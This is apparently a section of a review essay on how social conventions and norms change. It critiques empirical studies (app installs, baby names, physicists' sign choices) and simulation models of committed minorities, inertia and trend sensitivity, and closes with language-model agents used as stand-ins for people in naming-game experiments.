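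Differences between people can also be enough. Suppose everyone switches once a certain share of the population has switched, and these thresholds average 25% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. A few people have thresholds below zero and switch unprompted. The share then grows like this from round to round:

3% → 4% → 6% → 7% → 8% → 10% → 12% → 16% → 23% → 45% → 94% → 100%.

Growth in this example is slow at first because few people have low thresholds, and faster later because many have thresholds near the average. Nobody follows trends, or hesitates once their threshold is reached.

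An outside shock could produce a similar curve if a practice remained worthwhile for centuries and then lost its value within 20 years. Pure coordination with random error can also produce one, as it did in the simulations with more explorers. Fitting the curve more precisely won't identify the process, because each model has parameters that can lengthen the delay or speed up the change.

Records are more informative when the influences on a choice favor different options. When a popular option is losing users, researchers can distinguish the effect of popularity from the effect of the trend. Choices that people have to make again after circumstances change can reveal inertia.

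### Recent and total popularity of Facebook apps

*A Simple Generative Model of Collective Online Behaviour* (Gleeson, Cellai et al., 2013) uses hourly installation counts for 2,705 Facebook apps over 50 days in the summer of 2007. Users could see a list of the apps with the most installations overall and received updates about what their friends had just installed. An old app could rank high on the list while attracting little new interest.

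The researchers simulated each installation as a choice based on a mixture of total popularity and recent installations. Suppose one app has a million users and gained 1,000 yesterday, while another has 10,000 users and gained 5,000. A simulated user choosing by total popularity alone would be 100 times as likely to install the first app as the second, while one choosing by yesterday's installations alone would be five times as likely to install the second as the first.

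The model fitted well only when it gave most of the weight to recent installations and had a memory of roughly two days. Giving total popularity more than about 20% of the weight produced unacceptable errors. A version with a memory of only five hours matched the final distribution of popularity fairly well but got the apps' growth over time wrong, so checking only the final distribution would not have revealed the problem.

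Recent installations approximate a trend because they are the growth in an app's number of users. But they also affect which apps people hear about. A user who installs an app after seeing a friend do so may have just learned that it exists, and may not prefer growing apps. Recent installations can also predict later ones because both reflect the app's quality or advertising.

The data contain only totals for each app, so Gleeson and colleagues could not check whether the people who saw an update were the ones who installed the app. They also copied each app's first week from the data because early growth varied too much to model, so their model leaves out the period when a trend might matter most. People could install one app without giving up another, so the data cannot show inertia.

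### Momentum in baby names

Gureckis and Goldstone (2009), in *How You Named Your Child*, looked for momentum in the 1,000 most common American names for boys and girls in each year from 1880 to 2007. They predicted that a name would rise again if it had just risen and fall again if it had just fallen. These predictions were right only about 30% of the time in the 1880s but about 60% by 2006. French names showed a similar but smaller shift.

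Gureckis and Goldstone then modelled parents as comparing a name's recent popularity with its long-run average and favouring names whose recent popularity was higher. Adding this momentum effect improved the model's fit in almost every period, and the effect's estimated weight grew over time. They conclude that parents have become more attracted to rising names.

But the early figure is almost exactly what chance would produce. If a name's true popularity stays the same and its yearly count varies at random, the second of any three consecutive counts has a two-thirds chance of being the highest or lowest. The direction of change therefore repeats one-third of the time, even if no parent avoids rising names.

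Random variation matters most when counts are small. In 1880, about 600 of the boys' names on the list had 20 babies or fewer each, while the less common names on recent lists have a couple of hundred. With ten times as many babies, random variation is about a third as large relative to the count, so real trends are easier to see. This could also explain why momentum looked stronger for common names. Gureckis and Goldstone found that momentum still increased when they discarded half of the recorded babies, but halving the counts raises the relative variation by only about 40%.

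The recent 60% is well above one-third, so chance alone cannot explain it. A gradual rise and fall could, because on a smooth curve last year's direction usually predicts this year's. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) explains the rise and fall of names as an infection-like process with delay and memory. *The diffusion dynamics of choice* fits thousands of names with a model derived from research on how products spread. In such models, the totals can have momentum even if individual parents do not prefer rising names.

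Studying only successful items makes this problem worse. In *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, Denrell and Kovács (2015) followed 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* after 1989. In the full sample, a word that had just become more common had about 21% fewer expected mentions the next year than one that had held steady, other things being equal. Among the 977 words that had become popular and then faded, it had an estimated 12% more, although this result was significant only at the 10% level.

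The negative result doesn't show that writers avoid rising words either, because the sample includes misspellings that appeared once and vanished. But the reversal is a reason for caution about famous cases such as footbinding, which researchers chose because it eventually ended. Amato and colleagues likewise included only changes that had happened, so we cannot tell from their records how often a new spelling gained users for a few years and then failed.

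### Names that rise too fast

Rapid growth in a baby name's popularity seems to put people off it. Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens's 2009 paper, *How Adoption Speed Affects the Abandonment of Cultural Tastes*, followed thousands of French names over 100 years, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. Names that reached a given level of popularity 10% faster later declined 12.5% faster. American names showed the same pattern, and fast-rising names were given to fewer babies in total.

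Berger and Le Mens also asked 661 expectant American parents how likely they were to choose each of 30 names. Parents were less interested in names that had recently risen sharply, and their answers suggested they worried about choosing a short-lived fad. Unlike the birth records, the survey provides data on individuals, but it measures intentions rather than choices. The researchers also did not assign growth rates to names at random, so fast-rising names may have differed from the others in other ways.

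Gureckis and Goldstone cite the same survey as partial support for momentum. Parents overestimated how popular fast-rising names were, and were more willing to choose names they thought popular. So growth can both attract people by making an option look common and put them off by making it look like a fad. The first effect may look like trend sensitivity in a regression that includes actual popularity but not perceived popularity.

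The fear of fads probably matters less for conventions such as greetings than for names. Berger expects rapid growth in popularity to do little harm to functional products that reveal little about their owners, such as disk drives. Conventions that people use to express their identity, such as slang, might fall between greetings and names.

### Physicists and a choice of sign

A convention in physics provides something closer to a record of individual choices. In relativity, the formula for distance in space-time gives time and space opposite signs. Physicists can make time positive and space negative, or the reverse, without changing their predictions. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (Gautheron, 2025) identified the choice made in 22,500 papers.

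In single-author papers, where physicists don't have to agree with a colleague, most authors used the same sign nearly every time, even across different research areas. This is strong evidence of personal persistence, but not necessarily of inertia. Gautheron's model gives each author a fixed preference and does not test whether the last paper affects the next one, so a lifelong preference from graduate school would produce the same result. Changing signs also takes work and risks errors, because a physicist who reuses old calculations has to convert them.

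Co-authors tended to prefer the same sign. 66% of pairs agreed, weighted by how closely they collaborated, compared with the 55% expected if authors had chosen at random in proportion to each sign's overall frequency. The average alignment was 0.32, where 1 means that all pairs agree and 0 means that half do.

Much of this agreement comes from working in the same area. Research area alone predicted 67.7% of authors' preferences, and adding the preferences of their co-authors and the people they cited raised this only to 70.2%. Gautheron checked whether narrower topics could explain the co-author effect and concluded that they could not. But physicists may choose collaborators who already use their sign, or may have had the same supervisor as their co-authors, so the remaining association may not be due to influence alone. The analysis has no term for recent growth in either convention, so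 it provides no evidence on trend sensitivity.

When co-authors had different preferences, the preference of the last author, who tends to be more senior, most often prevailed. This could provide a test of inertia. Junior physicists who have just used a senior colleague's sign in a joint paper probably would not have chosen it alone. If they use that sign again in their next solo paper more often than similar physicists whose co-authors shared their preference, their last choice may be affecting their next one. Gautheron found 214 papers whose authors had conflicting preferences, and only some of those authors will have written a solo paper soon afterwards, so the test would need a larger collection. It would also have to rule out that the senior colleagues had persuaded the junior ones.

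## Building models of social norm change

Adoption records rarely show why people switched, so a modeller must choose which influences to include before looking at the adoption curve. Since 2021, researchers have applied the model from the board game to social networks, compared ways of promoting a new convention, and modelled people who follow a norm they privately dislike. Most borrowed or assumed values for the strength of inertia and trend sensitivity instead of measuring them.

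### The fitted model on a network

Everyone on the company board saw how the whole group had voted, but outside the laboratory people mostly see the choices of friends and colleagues. Gao and colleagues therefore gave each of 1,000 simulated people a fixed set of neighbours to coordinate with, and kept the weights from the 2021 study. They ran each setting 100 times and counted a run as a change of convention if at least 90% of the uncommitted people used the alternative in any of the first 20,000 rounds.

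The committed minority needed to tip the population was smaller on every type of network tested than in a population where everyone sees everyone. The table gives the approximate tipping points when people have eight neighbours on average and a quarter of the uncommitted are explorers. The first figure is calculated from the published weights in the same way as the earlier critical masses. Clustering is the extent to which a person's neighbours are also each other's neighbours.

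| Who sees whom | Committed share near the tipping point |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 24% |
| Networks with little clustering | 15% |
| Small-world network, clustering 0.2 | 11% |
| Small-world network, clustering 0.6 | 4% |

Small neighbourhoods help an alternative spread because a large share of a person's neighbours is more likely to use it by chance. If 15% of a population uses the alternative, a person with four randomly chosen neighbours has an 11% chance that at least half of them use it. With 20 neighbours, the chance is about one in 4,000. Clustering also helps because people in a tight group can sustain the alternative among themselves.

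Clustering also slows the change, because few links connect one cluster to the next. With clustering of 0.6 and 5% of people committed, the change typically took 6,000 to 7,000 rounds, and the number of users rose at a nearly constant rate. These simulated people had the same trend sensitivity as those in the 2021 simulations, so trend sensitivity does not guarantee a sudden change.

The weak point is the use of weights measured in fully connected groups to model behavior on networks. Gao and colleagues argue that the true values on networks are unlikely to differ from these by orders of magnitude. That may be right, but much smaller differences matter. Explorers and non-explorers behave very differently, even though their inertia differs by only a factor of about four.

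It is also unclear how much inertia and trend sensitivity contribute to the network results. As Gao and colleagues note, sparse and clustered networks already favoured change in earlier models based on coordination alone. Simulating the same networks with the inertia and trend weights set to zero, one at a time, would show what each adds.

Where the alternative's first users are placed also matters. The simulations in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* begin with these users in one compact cluster of 10% of the population, where they mostly see each other. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with a tipping point for committed people scattered at random.

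### Choosing where committed people sit

Gao and colleagues also ranked people by several measures of centrality, each time making the top-ranked people the committed minority. The measure that worked best was a version of Bonacich centrality that gives higher scores to people whose neighbours have few other neighbours. One committed person makes up half the neighbours of someone who has two, but only 5% of the neighbours of someone who has 20.

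On networks with a few very well-connected hubs, every ranking cut the required committed minority about tenfold, which would mean roughly 15 people in 1,000 instead of 150. On highly clustered networks, choosing people with the most neighbours, or people with well-connected neighbours, worked worse than choosing at random.

The same version of Bonacich centrality performed best in simulations on two real networks, one of 379 scientists who had written papers together and one of 1,095 Norwegian company directors. The simulations took only the links from these networks, and the simulated scientists and directors made their choices using the weights from the board game.

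Gao and colleagues found little or no advantage in introducing the committed minority gradually, in five or 15 groups, to create a trend that might attract people who like rising options. This is because the trend has little effect under the fitted weights. If 6% of the population is committed and arrives in five equal groups, one per round, each arrival raises the alternative's share by 1.2 percentage points, which multiplies an explorer's odds of choosing it by only about 1.04. Until the last group arrives, there are also fewer committed people than if all had been introduced at once.

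The trend may have been even weaker in these simulations. The published formula sums the changes among a person's neighbours but divides by the size of the whole population, so someone with eight neighbours could never see a trend above 0.8 percentage points. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes a population-wide trend, but anyone reusing the model should check the formula.

A different trend rule could also change the advice. In the model behind the theorem on trend sensitivity, a tiny rise has as much effect as a large one, so steadily adding a few recruits at a time might keep trend-followers on the alternative when adding a single large group would not. A campaigner would need to know how people respond to small rises, which the experiments so far have not established.

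### Incentives, trends and visibility

*On incentivizing innovation diffusion in a network of coordinating agents* (Zino and Ye, 2023) compares three policies: making the alternative more valuable, making its users more visible, and making people more likely to follow trends. It uses the earlier trend model, in which each person looks at a few randomly chosen people every round.

Visibility enters through a number *u*. At *u* = 0 everyone is equally likely to be noticed, and at *u* = 1 a user of the alternative is twice as likely to be noticed as a user of the status quo. If a share *z* of the population uses the alternative, the chance that any one contact uses it is

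(1 + *u*)*z* / (1 + *uz*).

With three contacts, their equations give the following results for the share of people who must adopt the alternative at the start for it to spread:

| Policy | Starting share needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Alternative worth up to twice as much | 50% |
| 4% chance of following the trend | 45% |
| Users 50% more visible | 23% |
| Users 50% more visible, and 4% chance of following the trend | 16% |
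| Users twice as visible | 12% |

Zino and Ye's text gives the third figure as about 10%, but their formula gives 45%. When users are 50% more visible, any starting share is enough once trend sensitivity reaches about 5%, rather than 11%.

I would not use this table to rank the policies, because it leaves out how hard each one is to carry out. Nobody knows whether it is easier to make users 50% more visible, perhaps by giving them stickers, or to get 4% of people to follow a trend. Value seems useless here only because people make no errors and still need two of their three contacts to use the alternative. Under the logit rule, even a small advantage would help.

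In the model, visibility makes the alternative look more popular than it is. When users of the alternative are twice as visible as other people and make up 12% of the population, they make up about 22% of the people noticed. Someone who realised this might discount what she saw.

Zino and Ye assumed a value for the strength of trend sensitivity. Inertia appears in their model only as a rule for breaking ties, which cannot occur with three contacts and equally good options. Zino and Ye acknowledge that the model as a whole still lacks real-world validation.

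In *Overcoming inaction*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) used agent-based modelling to study social interventions in environmental behaviour, work that Ye and Zino cite as an example of the field's practical importance. A modeller can't simply reuse the weights from the board game for such behaviour, because the game's two products were worth the same and cost nothing to choose, whereas taking the bus instead of driving can be slower whatever other people do.

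### Opinions, memory and movement

Two models from 2026 add other influences. Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026), in *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast*, treat what people do and what they think as separate. Actions are −1 for the status quo and +1 for the alternative, and opinions can lie anywhere between. For equally good options, a person chooses the alternative when

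λ × (average action she observes) + [2ω/(1 + ω)] × (average opinion she hears)

is positive, where λ and ω are the weights she gives to other people's actions and opinions. If both weights are 0.5 and everyone she observes still uses the status quo, the average opinion she hears must be above 0.75 before she switches.

With this model, Raineri and colleagues can compare a committed minority, which changes what people see others do, with a broadcast that changes opinions. The model has no trend term. Its only explicit inertia is that people keep their last choice in a tie. But the theorem that the population settles down also requires each person to count her own last action among those she observes. This is another form of inertia, and Raineri and colleagues assume its strength.

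*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) models a network in which people committed to an alternative convention move by swapping places with a neighbour. Everyone else follows the majority of what they have seen in their neighbourhood in the current round and a fixed number of past rounds. In many settings, the alternative always won eventually, and movement sped this up more than any other factor.

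Shymanski and colleagues describe memory as inertia, but in their model, as in the naming game, people remember others' choices, and their own last choice matters only in a tie. They assume the length of memory and include no trend term.

The way a model represents resistance to change can even reverse the effect of that resistance. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that a very small committed minority can overturn a convention when people have only a limited propensity to change their views, although one might expect this to require a larger minority. Modellers should therefore specify how resistance to change affects both people who still follow the status quo and those who have left it.

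### When a convention becomes a norm

A model of a norm needs more terms than a model of a convention, because people also respond to what they expect others to approve of and punish (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022, *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*).

In the fitted model, the alternative's lead depends on popularity *p*, a person's own last choice *x* and the trend Δ. Suppose she also privately prefers the alternative by an amount *v*, and expects a punishment for using it that is *s* when everyone else uses the status quo and shrinks in proportion as they switch. The lead could then become

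lead = *b*(2*p* − 1) + *k*(2*x* − 1) + *r*Δ + *v* − *s*(1 − *p*).

Expected punishment can have the same effect as inertia on people who have not yet switched. Suppose one person is a non-explorer, with *b* and *k* both 0.42, and another has the same *b* and no inertia but expects a punishment of *s* = 0.56. Neither has a private preference. When 25% of others use the alternative and there is no trend, each has a 0.7% chance of switching. After switching, the non-explorer has an 84% chance of choosing the alternative again, but the person who expects punishment still has a 0.7% chance. Modellers can therefore tell the two apart by looking at people who have recently switched.

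Punishment is harder to separate from coordination. The term −*s*(1 − *p*) equals (*s*/2)(2*p* − 1) − *s*/2. The first part is the same as a stronger wish to match others, and the second is the same as a private preference for the status quo. No amount of choice data alone can distinguish punishment from these two motives, so an experimenter has to vary the punishment or ask people what they expect.

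*Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* (Mittal, Constantino and Vasconcelos, 2024) models a population in which everyone's preference gradually moves from one option to the other. If the wish to conform is strong enough, the population can remain stuck on an option that people privately no longer prefer. Mittal and colleagues call this slowness to change "social inertia", but like the "cultural inertia" of De, Nau and Gelfand, it comes from conformity alone.

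Mittal and colleagues then add anticonformists, who gain from acting differently from those around them. Anticonformists help the population leave the old option, and if they have many neighbours, about a fifth as many are needed. Mittal and colleagues assume the strengths of conformity and preference. In the board game, returning to the status quo after most players had left it counted towards being an explorer, so some explorers may have been anticonformists. The fitted model cannot represent them because it does not allow a negative weight on coordination.

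A committed minority can also fail to overturn a norm. *Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025) models perceived norms with 20% committed innovators and reports three possible outcomes: people adopt the innovation, reject it, or enforce an unpopular norm. As an example of rejection, it describes a sanitation campaign that failed because local custom associated boiled water with illness. This resistance looks more like an objection to the new practice than attachment to one's own last choice.

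Group identity also complicates modelling, because people may care only about what their own group does. Ye and Zino give the example of wedding rings in the Netherlands, which Protestants wear on the right hand and Catholics on the left. A model that uses national popularity would treat a Dutch Catholic as facing a mixture of both customs, and might attribute her steady choice to inertia even though nearly everyone in her group does the same. Such cases need a measure of popularity within each group. People can also associate an option itself with a group, as when Ehret and colleagues used political labels, and the model then needs a preference for that option that differs between groups.

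### Data needed to choose between models

A record that could separate these explanations would include

- each person's choices in order, including the occasions when she reconsidered and kept the same option;
- what she could see before each choice;
- trends that vary independently of popularity;
- her private preference, and what she expected others to do, approve of and punish.

Thomas Valente's 1996 study shows why it matters what people could see. As Ye and Zino describe it, Valente used records of doctors in Illinois prescribing a new drug, Brazilian villagers adopting hybrid corn, and Korean women adopting family planning. The records also showed who was in contact with whom. Valente sorted people into four categories by when they adopted, and again by the share of their contacts who had already adopted at that point. Only slightly more than half fell into the same category both times,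 compared with the 28% expected if the two had been unrelated.

Some late adopters responded readily, but none of their contacts had adopted until late. Someone who looked only at adoption dates would mistake their delay for strong inertia.

Experiments also need to vary popularity among neighbours separately from the trend in the whole population, which was impossible in the board game. An experimenter could show each participant the choices of a few programmed neighbours and a randomly assigned recent trend for a larger group.

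Such an experiment would have to be large. If the regression from the board game is right, a rise of 10 percentage points increases the chance of choosing the alternative by about 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect against a baseline of 20%, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each of two groups, with each person making one choice. A rise of 25 points would require only about 470 per group, but testing such a steep trend would reveal little about how people respond to the slow changes found in most real conventions.

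Good methods already exist for studying expectations. Andrighetto and Vriens describe surveys that pay people for correctly guessing what others do or consider appropriate. Other experiments change what participants believe about others and test whether their behaviour changes too. One online experiment collected choices, beliefs and expectations every day for 30 days. Combining such a diary with randomised trends would address most of the list above. Researchers could then fit competing models to some of the groups and test them on the rest.

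### Language-model agents as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use populations of language-model agents instead. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that such agents form shared conventions without central control, and that a committed group can overturn those conventions. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) built on that work by measuring the critical mass needed to switch a population from one convention to another, for many pairs of conventions and in both directions.

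Their agents played a naming game, and each agent's prompt included a limited memory of its recent choices and what it had observed. Flint and colleagues then used the agents' responses to calculate what would happen in a very large population. With one DeepSeek model and words for emotions, they found the following critical masses:

| Pair of words | One direction | Other direction |
|---|---|---|
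| V and VI | 3% | Over 63% |
| I and V | 29% | 21% |
| II and VIII | None needed | Impossible |

The critical mass depends on which convention is established and which one the committed group promotes. Inertia alone wouldn't produce this pattern. If agents were equally attached to whatever they chose last and the words were otherwise equivalent, replacing either word with the other would take an equally large committed group. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to a preference for one word that emerges collectively from the agents' memories. Experimenters could check for the same asymmetry in people by establishing one name in half the groups and the other name in the rest.

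Flint and colleagues also found that a committed group can sometimes succeed by first moving the population to a third convention. Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention reduced the total commitment needed, but some made an otherwise impossible change possible. A model with only two options, like the one fitted to the board game, has no intermediate conventions and so cannot include these routes.

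There seems to be no published comparison of agents' inertia and trend sensitivity with the human estimates, though it would be fairly easy to make one. To measure inertia, a researcher can put an agent in the same situation thousands of times, changing only the agent's own last word. To measure trend sensitivity, she can keep each word's count in the agent's memory the same and reverse the order, so that a rising word becomes a falling one. People playing the same naming game would be a fairer comparison than people playing the board game, who saw the whole group.

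The second test needs another control, because a language model may give more weight to whatever comes last in its prompt. That would look like trend sensitivity even if the list had nothing to do with popularity. Repeating the test with the same memories in a different layout, with the rounds clearly numbered, would help rule this out.

Even if the agents closely matched people on average, they would not be good substitutes for them. Shymanski and colleagues cite recent assessments that language-model agents are inconsistent and biased in social simulations. The four models that Flint and colleagues tested were fairly small, and the easier direction of change between two words could differ between models. Each population was also made up of copies of one model, so it lacked the lasting personal differences that make some people try a new convention early and others hold out.
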